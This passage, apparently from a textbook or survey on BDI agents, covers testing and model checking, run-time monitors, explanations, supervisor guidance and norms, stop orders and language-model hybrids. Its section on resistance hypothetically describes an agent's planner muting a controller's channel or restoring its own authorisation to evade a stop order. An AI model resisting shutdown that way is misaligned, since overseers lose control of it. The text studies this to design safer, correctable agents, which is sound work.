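The goal !lose_time from the earlier example is a simple case. The program can pursue it by asking the crew to slow down or to fly a longer path. Suppose both rules are usable, either may come first, and each request may succeed or fail. Without failure recovery, there are two ways to succeed and two to fail. If the program tries the other rule after a failure, there are four ways to succeed, because either request can work at once or after the other has failed. There are still two ways to fail, one for each order.

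Winikoff and Cranefield extend this to a goal-plan tree in which every goal has *j* usable plans. If one plan can succeed in *s* ways and fail in *f* ways, then with failure recovery

ways for the goal to succeed = Σ (from *i* = 1 to *j*) [*j*! / (*j* − *i*)!] × *f*^(*i*−1) × *s*

ways for the goal to fail = *j*! × *f*^*j*

In each term of the sum, *i* − 1 plans fail before one succeeds, and the part in square brackets counts the orders in which the agent can choose them.

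The numbers of ways a plan can succeed (*s*) and fail (*f*) depend in turn on its subgoals. Suppose the plan has *k* subgoals, each with *S* ways to succeed and *F* ways to fail, with one action before the first subgoal, one between each subgoal and the next, and one after the last. All the subgoals must succeed, so *s* = *S*^*k*. The plan can fail at any step after the earlier ones have succeeded, so *f* = 1 + (*F* + *S*)(1 + *S* + … + *S*^(*k*−1)). At the bottom of the tree, a plan is a single action, with one way to succeed and one way to fail.

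With two plans for every goal and two subgoals for every plan above the bottom level, the formulas give:

| Levels of goals | Actions in the program | Ways to succeed and fail, no recovery | Ways to succeed and fail, with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 and 2 | 4 and 2 |
| 2 | 14 | 8 and 26 | 1,024 and 1,922 |
| 3 | 62 | 128 and 614 | 6.33 × 10¹² and 1.82 × 10¹³ |

Running the 62-action program in every possible way would take nearly 780 years at a thousand tests a second. Someone, or some other program, would also have to judge whether each run was correct, because a run can succeed and still do the wrong thing. Winikoff and Cranefield give the example of a traffic controller that successfully sets every light at a junction to green.

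Failure recovery causes most of the growth, but a designer can't simply remove it, because goals would then fail much more often. In a tree with four levels, three plans per goal, three subgoals per plan and a 5% chance that each action fails, the main goal fails 98% of the time without recovery and 0.86% of the time with it.

Real runs may rarely contain so many failures, so Winikoff and Cranefield counted only runs in which at most 10% of the actions fail. For a program with three levels, three plans per goal and three subgoals per plan, about 8.7 × 10⁴⁷ successful runs remained. They concede that real programs don't have such regular trees, but irregular ones can be just as hard to test. They also studied a goal with only two plans. One performs an action and then posts the same goal again, and the other performs a single action. This program has about 3.8 × 10¹³ successful runs of up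 to 62 actions. The formulas apply only to agents that automatically try another plan when one fails, so they don't cover recovery rules that programmers write themselves, as many do in Jason.

### Covering branches instead of runs

Demanding a test for every run is a very strict standard. Winikoff and Cranefield defend it by arguing that an agent's history matters, since a plan may work when the agent tries it first but not after a failed plan has changed the world. *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) repeated the analysis with a looser standard, *branch coverage*, which requires tests to follow each branch at least once but not every combination of branches.

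The 62-action program then needs only 141 tests, and one with 627 actions needs 10,777. Running either number of tests is feasible. An ordinary program with 62 statements needs at most 62 tests, or 122 if it has a typical amount of error-handling code. BDI programs were harder to test than ordinary ones in most of the cases Winikoff compared, but the BDI program with 776 actions needed 1,585 tests, while an ordinary program of the same size could need as many as 6,940.

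Testers generally regard branch coverage as a minimum because it can miss faults. In the aircraft program, one test with a steady light wind and another in which the wind strengthens on pass 4 would together execute every step of R1, R2, R4 and R5. Both tests would succeed, but QF001 would still be at risk from a change of wind on pass 3.

Model checking can do better than either kind of testing because when two runs reach the same state, the checker explores what comes next only once. But this saves little if the agent records its history. For example, a program that stores a belief about every refused request is in a different state after each sequence of refusals, even if everything else is the same.

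### Learned components and checks during a run

Everything so far assumes that a checker can use the agent's rules to work out what the agent may do. If part of the agent is learned, how much of a proof still holds depends on which part.

A proof about the agent's choices can still hold if a neural network estimates the headwind and hand-written rules choose the speed. Dennis and colleagues already check the agent with every combination of listed beliefs, so the proof doesn't depend on whether a sensor or a network supplies them. The assumption that the beliefs are correct is harder to justify. Engineers can measure how often the network was right in past cases, but that doesn't guarantee it will be right in new ones.

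If the agent learns which of its written rules to prefer, the checker can consider every choice of usable rule. A property that holds for every choice then holds whatever the agent learns. This works for "never request a low speed in a strong wind" but may not work for "eventually get a landing slot", which can depend on the agent choosing the right rule.

Guarantees weaken most when the learned component produces the actions itself. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents that run on large language models, describes systems that treat the model as a non-deterministic oracle, in effect allowing for any answer it might give. The states in these systems record facts such as whether a user has logged in or the agent has exceeded its budget. Checking them can establish that the surrounding program will block a forbidden action, but not that the model will produce a sensible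 one.

The survey also describes probabilistic model checking, which calculates the chance of reaching an unsafe state. Someone has to supply the probability of each step, and for a learned component these probabilities would be estimates from past behaviour. Further training could make the estimates out of date, along with earlier tests and proofs.

A designer can recover some of what is lost by checking the agent while it runs. A *run-time monitor* compares each step of the current run with a stated property. It doesn't have to analyze everything the agent might do, so it can check a learned component as easily as a set of rules. In the original trace, a monitor that checked each request before the program sent it would have found ask(slow) alongside the belief wind(strong) on pass 5, and could have blocked the request.

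A monitor can enforce this kind of rule because the agent would break it at a definite moment. "QF001 eventually lands" has no such moment, since the aircraft might always land later. The designer would have to set a deadline, such as 19:05, and even then the monitor could only report that the aircraft had missed it. The designer must also provide a safe alternative to any blocked action, because QF001 still has to fly at some speed. If the monitor relies on the agent's beliefs, a wrong wind reading will mislead both.

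Dennis and colleagues suggest that an agent might also check new plans before adopting them. For example, the program that composed rule H3 could have checked it against a constraint on delaying other flights, if the program had such a constraint. Some checks in the satellite study took over an hour, and QF001 had three minutes to lose, so this check would have to be much faster.

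## Explaining, redirecting and stopping a BDI agent

A BDI agent's records can help a controller understand why the agent made a bad request, because each action belongs to a plan rule that the agent chose for some goal while it had certain beliefs. A monitor can block the request without giving the controller this explanation. A supervisor can also use the records to redirect the agent, by limiting which rules it may choose or by withdrawing a goal.

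### Reading an explanation off the plan rules

In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues developed a method for BDI agents to answer the question "Why did you do that?" It draws on research that found people explain their own behaviour by citing beliefs, desires and *valuings*. A valuing is a positive or negative attitude to an action or its outcome, and the method treats it as a preference for one option over another.

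The method works on a goal-plan tree. For example, rules L1 to L4 get QF001 its landing slot by having it lose time or swap with the flight ahead. In this example, the program has just asked the crew to slow down, which requires radio contact. Flight B is ahead, and other traffic blocks the longer path.

| Part of the explanation | Where the method finds it | For the request to slow down |
|---|---|---|
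| Desire | The goals and plans above the action in the tree | The program wanted to get its slot by losing time |
| Belief that made the action possible | The conditions of the action and of the rules above it | It was in radio contact with the crew |
| Belief that ruled out another option | Conditions of other rules that were false | The longer path was not free |
| Valuing | Other rules that were usable but not chosen | It preferred losing time to swapping with flight B |

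People often have a particular alternative in mind when they ask why. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) extends the method to questions such as "Why slow down instead of flying a longer path?" Both options are ways of losing time, so the answer leaves out the desire to lose time and the comparison with swapping, and keeps only the radio contact and the blocked path. Winikoff tested how much this shortens explanations on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Once full explanations had more than about ten items, the median length of the contrastive ones stayed roughly constant as the full ones grew.

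The valuings need careful interpretation because the method infers them from the program's choice. If the program could have swapped but did something else, the method lists a preference for the other action. But this program takes the first usable rule, so that preference means only that L1 comes before L2 in the file. Winikoff notes that a designer can add the reasons for a preference to the tree.

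Failed attempts cause a worse problem because the definitions assume that the agent picks one option and carries it out. In the earlier example, the crew refused to slow down, so the program fell back on swapping with flight B. If the method were applied unchanged, the explanation would be that the program preferred swapping to losing time, even though it had tried losing time first. The program would have to record the refusal and include it in the explanation.

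Explanations can also expose faults. In the five-rule program traced earlier, QF001 requested a low speed on pass 5, when the wind was strong, because of a rule it had chosen on pass 2, when the wind was light. Winikoff's definitions attach a time to each belief, so a programmer reading the explanation would see that the condition was out of date. Without the times, the explanation would give light wind as the reason for the request.

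Dennis and Oren's *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue* deals with disagreements about what happened. Two participants gradually reveal their versions of the events, beliefs and plans behind an action until they find where the versions differ. For example, a controller might assume that the program already had the report of strong wind when it chose to slow down, and the dialogue would show that the report arrived one pass later.

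### What people prefer, and whether it helps them predict

*Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) reports a survey in which participants imagined that a phone assistant had unexpectedly bought them a bus ticket home. They ranked five explanations, each built from a different combination of elements. Including a valuing multiplied the odds of an explanation being preferred by about eleven. An example of a valuing is that the bus was quicker and speed mattered most to the user. Including beliefs roughly doubled the odds, and including desires raised them by 72%. The favourite explanation combined beliefs with a valuing, although two of the others were shorter.

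Goals did better in *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, an earlier study by Broekens, Harbers and colleagues that did not test valuings. Thirty people rated explanations of eleven steps in making pancakes. Ten saw the goal directly above each action, ten saw the belief that made it possible, and ten saw what came next. Explanations that gave the goal above the action were rated slightly better on average, but some steps were clearer with the next goal, and every action seemed to need at least one further element. In *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents*, Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer (2010) asked 20 trainees which of four ways of generating explanations they found most useful.

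Winikoff's 2026 experiment included a group that received no explanation. The experiment used three scenarios with a pancake-making robot and three with a search-and-rescue drone. Checks for inattentive or inconsistent answers reduced the 161 respondents to 104.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Do people prefer contrastive explanations to full ones? | In two scenarios yes, in two they preferred full ones, and in two there was no significant difference |
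| Which kind leads to more trust? | Contrastive, with median scores of 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone, out of 5 |
| Does explaining increase trust compared with not explaining? | No significant difference |
| Does explaining make people surer that the system acted correctly? | No, and in two scenarios people given full explanations were less sure than people given none |

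Winikoff suggests that long or complicated explanations may reduce confidence. A contrastive explanation can also assume the wrong alternative. In one scenario, the explanation covered why a robot used a spatula instead of tossing a pancake, but left out that the pancake was ready to turn. Participants who had never thought of tossing it may have found this unhelpful.

The systems in this experiment were working properly, so more trust was appropriate. The results do not show whether explanations help people notice when an agent is wrong, and a supervisor needs to know this more than they need to know which explanation people like.

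These four studies also did not ask people to predict what an agent would do. *Explainable Goal Recognition* (2023) had participants watch six unfinished clips of Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes to set places, and predict what a program would guess the player's goal to be. Those who received the program's explanations predicted its guesses significantly better. This is some evidence that explanations help people anticipate a program's output, but the program was not a BDI agent choosing its next action.

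People who can predict a teammate should coordinate better with it, so teamwork is a more practical test of explanations. *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork* (Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) used a game in which people and agents deliver coloured blocks in a fixed order. The players cannot see each other, and two of them waste time if they search the same room or fetch the same block. Explanations of the agents' behaviour improved people's experience of the game but did not always improve the team's performance.

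### Guidance from a supervisor

If a controller learns that QF001 delayed flight B to get its own slot, she may want to prevent this from happening again without rewriting the program. In *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance*, Myers and Morley (2002) describe how a supervisor can give instructions to PRS-based agents while they run. One kind of instruction limits what an agent may decide on its own, for example by requiring permission before any swap. The other, called a *strategy preference*, favours or excludes certain ways of achieving a goal.

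A strategy preference has two parts. One describes when it applies, in terms of the agent's beliefs, goals and plans in progress. The other describes which plans the agent should then use. To make this possible, programmers label each plan rule with *features*. If they labelled L2 "affects other flights", the controller could write:

- When: QF001 has the goal of getting a slot.
- Then: use no rule with the feature "affects other flights".

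The interpreter applies this instruction after it finds the usable rules and before it chooses one. It finds L1 and L2, removes L2 because of its label, and chooses L1, the only rule left. If losing time then fails, the goal fails too, and flight B keeps its slot.

Labels can extend an instruction to plans that nobody has written yet. When Myers and Morley's agent combines plans, the combination has the features of all its parts. If the program that composed H3 worked this way, a label on H2, the rule that moves another aircraft out of the holding area, would carry over to H3. The controller's instruction would then exclude H3 even if she had never seen it. This works only if a programmer has labelled H2 correctly.

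### When instructions conflict

Removing every plan that breaks an instruction works until two instructions conflict. If one requires a plan and another forbids it, the agent has no plan left to choose. Myers and Morley distinguish these direct conflicts from indirect ones, where the plans are compatible when chosen but interfere later, for example because both need the same vehicle. Direct conflicts are easy to detect, but Myers and Morley leave indirect ones as an open problem.

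Their solution for direct conflicts is to give each instruction a priority and rank the plans:

score of a plan = sum of the priorities of instructions it satisfies − sum of the priorities of those it violates

Suppose the three ways of dealing with QF001's early arrival were all rules for one goal, and the controller had given three instructions with priorities 5, 4 and 3:

| Option | Leave other flights alone (5) | Keep the present speed (4) | Save fuel (3) | Score |
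|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Satisfied | Violated | Satisfied | 4 |
| Fly a longer path | Satisfied | Satisfied | Violated | 6 |
| Swap with flight B | Violated | Satisfied | Satisfied | 2 |

Every option violates something, so a strict filter would reject them all. Using the ranking, the agent takes the longer path, or slows down if that path is blocked.

The ranking also lets several minor instructions together outweigh a major one. With the longer path blocked, suppose the controller adds "make fewer requests to the crew" with priority 2, and only swapping satisfies it. The score for slowing down falls to 2 and the score for swapping rises to 4, so the program delays flight B despite the highest-priority instruction. To ensure that an instruction is never outweighed, the controller would have to give it a priority greater than the sum of all the others. For a real prohibition, a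 strict filter is safer, even though it may leave the agent with no plan.

An instruction can also conflict with what the agent is already doing. Myers and Morley's test system simulated disaster relief, with each agent controlling a truck or helicopter. An agent could start a new task, postpone it or ignore it. Suppose the supervisor wants agents to respond to large medical emergencies at once, but a truck is busy delivering supplies. The plan for responding at once requires a free vehicle, so the truck's agent would not normally consider that plan.

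Myers and Morley therefore let the agent run a *resolution plan* before the one the supervisor wants. The resolution plan pauses or ends the current task and cleans up after it, for instance by leaving the supplies at a local depot. The agent can't return to an earlier saved state because it has already changed the world. Programmers have to write the clean-up steps by hand, which was manageable here because each task had fewer than five subtasks. The agent interrupts a task only if the new one has at least equal priority and the current one is not close to finished. This rule is sensible for allocating trucks, but a supervisor who needs an agent to stop immediately should not have to depend on it.

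### Obligations and prohibitions

*Norms* are standing obligations and prohibitions, often shared by many agents, whereas a supervisor's instructions apply to particular circumstances. De Silva and colleagues exclude agents with obligations from their survey because Bratman's original model does not include obligations among its attitudes. Broersen, Dastani and colleagues add obligations in *The BOID Architecture* (2001) as a fourth component beside beliefs, intentions and desires. The designer decides which component takes priority when they conflict. Obligations override desires in a "social" agent, and the reverse is true in a "selfish" one.

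A norm can act at different points in the interpreter's cycle, and the same prohibition can have quite different effects at each. For QF001, a prohibition on taking another flight's slot could work in these ways:

| Where the norm acts | What it does | What it misses or disrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting a goal | Rejects the goal "take flight B's slot" | L2, which takes the slot as a means to a permitted goal |
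| Choosing a plan rule | Removes L2 from the usable rules | Any rule the program chose before the norm took effect |
| Performing an action | Blocks swap(B), whichever rule contains it | It may interrupt a plan halfway, after other steps have already had effects |

The goal-level norm is the easiest to read but the weakest here, because the harm comes from how the program pursues the goal. The action-level norm is the hardest to evade. It works best alongside a norm on plan choice, so that the program rarely starts a plan it will have to abandon.

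An obligation usually has to add a goal or plan instead of removing one. If QF001's program must report any expected delay, believing that QF001 will be late should give it the goal of reporting this, and it needs a rule for doing so. In *Norm-based Behaviour Modification in BDI Agents* (Meneguzzi and Luck, 2009), the agent changes its plan library while a norm is in force, suppressing plans that would break a prohibition and adding plans for meeting an obligation.

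Norms, like instructions, can conflict. Myers and Morley describe how Dignum and colleagues (2000) express norms in a logic of obligation and use higher-level norms to settle these conflicts. For example, an air traffic system might have a higher-level norm that keeping aircraft apart comes before punctuality.

### What a stop order has to change

Suppose the controller wants the program to stop trying to land QF001 at 19:00, though a 19:00 landing is still possible. Whether her order works depends on the program's commitment strategy. Rao and Georgeff describe a commitment as having two parts, the condition the agent is committed to and the condition under which it gives up the commitment, so a stop order has to bring about the second condition.

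| Commitment | What the controller would have to tell the program |
|---|---|
| Blind | That QF001 has landed at 19:00, which is false |
| Single-minded | That it has landed, or that 19:00 is now impossible because the runway is closed, both of which are false |
| Open-minded | That she has withdrawn the goal, which is true |

With the first two strategies, the controller can stop the program through its beliefs only by deceiving it. This is bad practice and has side effects. For example, a program that believes the runway is closed may run the circling rule its programmers wrote for that situation. The controller can stop the program by telling it the truth if it uses open-minded commitment, or if its persistent goal depends on her still wanting the landing.

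Even an open-minded agent needs code to carry out a stop order. The formula for open-minded commitment lets the agent give up an intention when it loses the goal, but doesn't specify how the goal is lost. Rao and Georgeff's seven-step loop drops attitudes that have succeeded or become impossible, but has no step for dropping a goal that somebody has withdrawn. AgentSpeak(L) treats a stop order like any other event, so the agent doesn't respond to it unless a plan rule matches.

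The code also has to find everything that serves the goal. At one point in the earlier trace, the aircraft program had two intentions for adjusting the flight, and deleting only the newer one would have left the older one to request a low speed. After the program stops, QF001 will continue at the last speed requested, and other programs will keep planning around its 19:00 slot until they receive new information. A good stop procedure is therefore more like aborting a goal, which includes a final clean-up, than dropping it.

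### Could the agent resist?

A classical BDI agent does not normally resist being stopped. It acts only when an event triggers one of its plan rules, and it does not work out that being stopped would prevent it from achieving a goal such as landing. It can resist only if a programmer has written a rule that interferes with stopping.

Programmers can write such a rule by accident. For example, the earlier rule D2 keeps posting its goal until the aircraft is on time. If a stop order deletes the current adjustment but not D2, the program will soon make another. If the stop order works by making a plan fail, a recovery rule may treat the failure as an ordinary one and try again. Both programs would look defiant to the controller, although neither represents the order as something to overcome.

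If the program used a planner, obstructing the controller could become a step towards the goal. Suppose one of the program's rules mutes a radio channel when there is interference. The planner has to find a sequence of actions that ends with QF001 landing at 19:00, and it predicts that the controller will send a stop order at 18:50. Slowing down alone would fail, because the order would stop the program before it had finished adjusting. Muting the controller's channel and then slowing down would succeed. Preventing the order from arriving has become a subgoal, although nobody wrote it and the original goal has not changed.

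This can happen only if the planner's model includes the stop order and its effects, some available action can block the order, and nothing in the goal or the norms excludes that action. AgentSpeak(PL), as described earlier, doesn't meet the first condition, because it plans with the effects of the agent's own rules and doesn't predict what people will do. A more accurate model of the world would remove this protection.

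Myers and Morley's resolution plans make a false precondition true so that the agent can use a plan the supervisor prefers. If a designer implemented stop orders by making "authorised" a precondition of every plan, and some resolution plan could set it to true, the agent might restore its own authorisation, just as it frees a busy truck. Only the supervisor should therefore be able to change the agent's permission to act.

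The best-known published account of this problem is *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. Such a system should at least tolerate being shut down, and it should not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should also repair its safety measures or report when they are broken, and make sure any new systems it builds are corrigible too.

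An open-minded aircraft program with a working stop procedure meets the requirement to tolerate shutdown. It also doesn't deceive anyone, since it has no rules for doing so. But if the controller's channel failed, the program would carry on without reporting the failure unless a programmer had written a rule for that. The program accepts correction mostly because of what it cannot do, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how an agent with more general abilities would behave.

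Soares and colleagues analyse agents that choose whatever action has the highest expected value. If such an agent values completing its task more than being shut down, it has a reason to disable its shutdown button, and if it values shutdown more, it has a reason to get the button pressed. When a shutdown order arrives, a BDI interpreter can avoid part of this difficulty by deleting the agent's goal without having the agent weigh the order against its other options. However, this does not stop a planner from acting earlier to keep the order from arriving.

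### Orders an agent should refuse

Some researchers argue that agents should not accept every order. In *"Sorry, I Can't Do That"*, Briggs and Scheutz (2015) describe a robot that checks a request before adopting it as a goal. The robot considers whether it knows how to do the task, whether it can do it now, whether the speaker has the authority to ask, and whether doing it would break a norm. When a person tells the robot to walk off the edge of a table, it refuses and explains that there is no support ahead. It agrees once the person promises to catch it.

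Their case is strong for new goals. QF001's program should refuse if flight B's program tells it to give up its slot, because flight B has no authority over it. It should also refuse a mistyped instruction to descend through another aircraft's path. A person who gives an order may lack information that the agent has. If the agent gives a reason for refusing, she can correct the order or supply information the agent lacks, as the promise to catch the robot did.

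But an agent judges an order using its own beliefs, and somebody may be trying to stop it because those beliefs are wrong. If a faulty sensor tells QF001's program that the runway is clear, the program will have no reason to break off the approach, and a controller who can see a vehicle on the runway will have to argue with the program. An agent that refuses to stop lets any harm continue, while refusing to start a task usually leaves things as they were. A designer can therefore let an agent question new goals, but not orders to stop that come from its authorised supervisor.

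Stopping can occasionally be dangerous too. If QF001 is turning away from another aircraft, dropping every intention at once could leave the two on a collision course. The designer can deal with this in advance by making the stop order start a fixed fallback procedure. The program completes any manoeuvre needed to keep aircraft apart, then hands QF001 to a human controller. The agent then doesn't have to judge whether to obey, but somebody has to check that the fallback ends promptly and doesn't become a way for the agent to carry on after a stop order.

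## Combining BDI agents with language models

To give QF001's program any of the orders discussed so far, a controller would have to write them in the program's notation. A large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, could translate her orders into it. Researchers have also used such models to judge conditions, write plan rules or make all of an agent's decisions. These designs differ mainly in how much they leave to ordinary code.

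| What the language model does | What ordinary code decides | What has the last word on action |
|---|---|---|
| Translates between people and the agent | Everything after the message arrives | Hand-written rules |
| Judges whether a rule's condition is met | How to combine the judgements and carry out the rule | Hand-written rules, or a learned policy if no rule works |
| Writes new plan rules | Which actions exist and when a rule runs | The interpreter, although the steps it runs are the model's |
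| Goes through the whole cycle | How to carry out the model's answer | The model |

### Translating between people and an agent

In 2025 Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, in *Let Me Talk to You!*, described ChatBDI, which lets people converse with existing Jason agents without changing the agents' source code. While the system runs, ChatBDI sends each agent extra plan rules for reporting its beliefs, triggers and conditions. Suppose a controller types "It's blowing hard at the next waypoint" to the five-rule aircraft program:

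1. ChatBDI gets the expressions that the program uses, such as slot(T), wind(light) and wind(strong).
2. It converts the sentence and each expression into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and finds the closest match. If nothing is close enough, the controller sees a message that the program has not understood.
3. The language model works out whether the sentence gives information, asks for it or requests an action.
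4. The model adapts the matching expression to the sentence, which here gives wind(strong).
5. The program adds wind(strong) to its beliefs, and R5 responds as it would to any other wind report.

The model has no part in deciding how to respond to the wind. But if it wrongly writes wind(light) at step 4, the message looks normal, so the program adopts a false belief and applies its rules to it correctly.

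Gatti and colleagues tested the translation on 229 sentences from ten domains, including banking, cooking and car control. They compared open models that run on a laptop but did not include another translation method as a baseline.

| Task | Average accuracy | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Find the matching expression | 82.9% | 87.3% |
| Identify the kind of message | 63.6% | Over 90% |
| Write the exact content | 25.2% | 45% |

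On average, the models got both the kind of message and the content right 17.5% of the time. Some wrong answers differed from the right ones only in capital letters or quotation marks, which extra code could correct. In other ways the test was easier than real use. When a model had to write the content, it received expressions of the correct type, as if the search for a match had already succeeded. The test also covered only statements and questions, not orders such as "stop trying for 19:00", where a mistake could do the most harm.

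The other evidence comes from two demonstrations. In one, a user questions a household robot and the agents it works with. In the other, a person joins an auction among software bidders and wins with his second bid. Both used existing programs with only minor technical adjustments, which supports the claim that ChatBDI is general. Gatti and colleagues accept that this generality means giving up some control, and that an older system, Dial4JaCa, is more reliable in specialised domains such as allocating hospital beds. In *Raise BDI Agents, First Steps*, Gatti uses ChatBDI with agents that have bodies in three-dimensional virtual worlds.

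ChatBDI also translates in the other direction. If a controller asks how the program handles a change of wind, ChatBDI fetches the plan rule, and the model describes it in ordinary language. Gatti and colleagues warn that the model may distort the agent's meaning, so the controller should read the rule itself for an important decision.

### Judging whether a condition is met

NatBDI, which Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso (2024), in *BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments*, introduced, keeps its beliefs as ordinary sentences. Programmers write its plan rules in structured English. Rule R2 of the aircraft program might become:

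```
IF your task is to adjust the flight
CONSIDERING the headwind is light
THEN:
warn the flight behind,
ask the crew to slow down
```

Each time the agent acts, it receives a new description of its surroundings and replaces its old beliefs with the sentences in that description. A language model then compares every condition of a rule with every belief and answers yes or no to whether the condition follows from the belief. Ordinary code accepts the rule if each condition follows from at least one belief, then carries out the steps written in the rule's plan. If no rule is usable, or a plan fails, a separate policy trained by reinforcement learning chooses the actions one at a time.

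This saves the programmer from foreseeing every wording, since "there is only a gentle breeze on the nose" could satisfy the condition in R2. But the model can make an error in any comparison, and one wrong yes satisfies the condition. If the model wrongly accepts 1% of irrelevant beliefs and the agent has thirty of them, it will accept a false condition about 26% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. The method can also miss conclusions that depend on two beliefs together. For example, "QF001 will be late" may follow from its speed and remaining distance, but not from either alone.

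Ichida and colleagues tested NatBDI on two tasks in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science. The agent had to put a non-living thing in a container in the first task and melt a substance in the second. The baseline was the learned policy with no written rules. The table gives average scores out of 1, over 75 variations of the first task and nine of the second.

| Task | No rules | About half the rules | All the rules |
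|---|---|---|---|
| Find a non-living thing | 0.66 | 0.84 (15 rules) | 0.98 (30 rules) |
| Melt a substance | 0.03 | 0.36 (7 rules) | 0.67 (13 rules) |

The improvement is large, but the rules already contained much of the solution. Ichida and colleagues wrote them after studying step-by-step solutions that came with the tasks, and used a search program to find good routes between rooms. The learned policy had to discover all of this by trial and error. A better test of the language model's contribution would have compared NatBDI with an ordinary BDI agent that had the same rules in formal notation.

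The rules also did not cover a broken stove, which occurred in some variations of the melting task. Even with all thirteen rules, the agent took an average of about seventeen actions under the learned policy, and these added nothing to its score.

The choice of language model greatly affected the results. The largest model, with 355 million parameters, was right 90.8% of the time on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, while the smallest was right 82.2% of the time. With the same rules, the score for melting was 0.67 with the largest model and 0.23 with the smallest. Small differences in accuracy compound because a plan with subgoals needs several correct judgements in succession. At accuracies of 90.8% and 82.2%, the chance of five correct judgements in a row would be about 62% and 38%.

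### Writing new plan rules

When QF001 had no way left to lose three minutes, the AgentSpeak(PL) planner could compose a new rule only because someone had described the effects of the existing ones. In *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues instead generate the new rule with a language model, which relies on the ordinary meaning of the names and descriptions in the program.

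Their test agent has to reach its home on a grid, where it can perceive only the squares around it. It can move, but it starts without any rules for getting home. One cycle goes as follows:

1. The agent adopts the goal !reach(home) and finds no rule for it.
2. Ordinary code builds a prompt from the goal, the agent's beliefs and the actions it knows, with the programmer's descriptions of each.
3. The model writes plan rules in a fixed format. A good set would have the agent stop if it is at home, move towards home if home is in sight, and otherwise move in any free direction and try again.
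4. Ordinary code extracts the rules from the reply and adds them to the plan library.
5. The interpreter chooses a usable rule and carries it out. If the rule contains a subgoal that the model has invented, such as finding a free direction, the agent asks the model for a rule for that too.

The language model can take several seconds to reply, so Ciatto and colleagues recommend suspending only the intention that needs the new rule. An aircraft program could then still respond to a change in the wind while waiting for the reply.

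The model infers a goal's meaning from its name and description, which an ordinary interpreter does not do. A misleading description can therefore cause the wrong behaviour even if every hand-written rule is correct.

Ciatto and colleagues ran the task five times with each of four models from 2024 and 2025 and compared the results with three rules written by experts.

| Author of the rules | Runs in which the agent got home | Rules per run | Invented beliefs per run |
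|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5 of 5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 3 of 5 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2 of 5 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 5 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Experts | All | 3 | 0 |

The agent got home in 11 of the 20 runs. Five runs per model are too few to rank the models reliably, and newer models might do much better. Gemini wrote the most rules that would work for any object, not just home, but it succeeded least often. Invented beliefs may have caused some of the failures, because a rule can never run if its condition requires a belief that nothing in the agent adds.

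Ciatto and colleagues let the new rules include new goals and beliefs, but only actions that the agent already has. This limits what the agent can do, but only loosely. If the program for QF001 had asked a model for help, the model could have suggested moving flight C out of the holding area, as the planner did in rule H3, because the program already has an action for that. Describing the action as only for emergencies might prevent this, but checking the finished rule in ordinary code would be safer.

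### Running the whole cycle from prompts

Some designs use belief, desire and intention as headings for the model to fill in. *From Blueprint to Reality* (2026) simulates people deciding, for example, whether to adopt a new technology. It expresses each decision as

Act ← BDI(f, B, D, I, S, M)

where B, D and I are the beliefs, desires and intentions, S is the person's place in a social structure, M is memory and f is the language model. The beliefs combine facts such as education with events in the current round, and the desires might include mastering the technology or gaining the family's recognition. The intention draws on both, and on memory, to produce a decision.

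An aircraft program built this way would send the model a wind report and a landing slot. The model might reply with the belief that the headwind is strong, the desire to land at 19:00 and the intention to request a high speed. Ordinary code would then only have to send the request. The model could make an error under any heading, and if it wrote "strong headwind" followed by "request a low speed", the program would still send the request unless a programmer had added a check. The headings also do not commit the agent to its intention, which lasts into the next round only if the program includes it in the next prompt and the model keeps to it.

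Under the definition used so far, a program like this is a BDI agent in the full sense only if it has separate parts that store and use beliefs, desires and intentions. Gatti and colleagues make a similar distinction when they describe other researchers' work as using BDI-inspired prompts but not BDI agents.

*MemeEconomy* (2026) uses the headings more modestly, to compare what agents write with what they choose. Its agents choose internet memes to post to earn "karma", a popularity score. In each round, an agent writes what it understands about the memes and whether it recognises any harm in them, then how it ranks ethics against karma, and finally which meme it will post and where. The researchers do not assume that these statements reveal how the model reached its choice, because language models often rationalise their answers afterwards.

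### A common format for beliefs, desires and intentions

If a model writes its beliefs and intentions as free text, they will be hard for other programs to query. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) offers a standard format. An ontology is a formal vocabulary that specifies what kinds of things exist in a domain and how they can be related. In this one, beliefs, desires and intentions are states that last for a period, and forming an intention is an event that produces such a state.

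Zuppiroli and colleagues designed the ontology to answer eighteen questions, including which beliefs led to a desire, what plan an intention specifies, what justifies it, and which states were valid at a given time. For QF001, the record could show that the intention to request a low speed was based on the belief that the headwind was light, and that this belief ended at 18:43. A program that searched for intentions whose supporting beliefs had ended would then have found the faulty request before the crew received it.

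The paper demonstrates two uses of the ontology. In one, a language model receives the ontology along with its task, to test whether this helps it detect contradictions and describe mental states coherently. In the other, a reasoning platform called SEMAS turns database entries into an agent's beliefs and writes the agent's new attitudes back to the database. The running agent thus uses the ontology to represent and manage its beliefs, desires and intentions. A correctly formatted record can still be inaccurate, since a model could enter a false justification.

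### Letting the model propose and the rules decide

Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, proposes a general division of labour. Language models may suggest beliefs and draft plans, but explicit rules should determine which of them the agent adopts, whether it continues with them and when it revises them. The rules work at three points:

- Before the agent commits itself to a goal or plan, an *adoption filter* checks that it is feasible and permitted, and may require a person's approval.
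- While the plan runs, an *execution monitor* checks that the conditions for it still hold.
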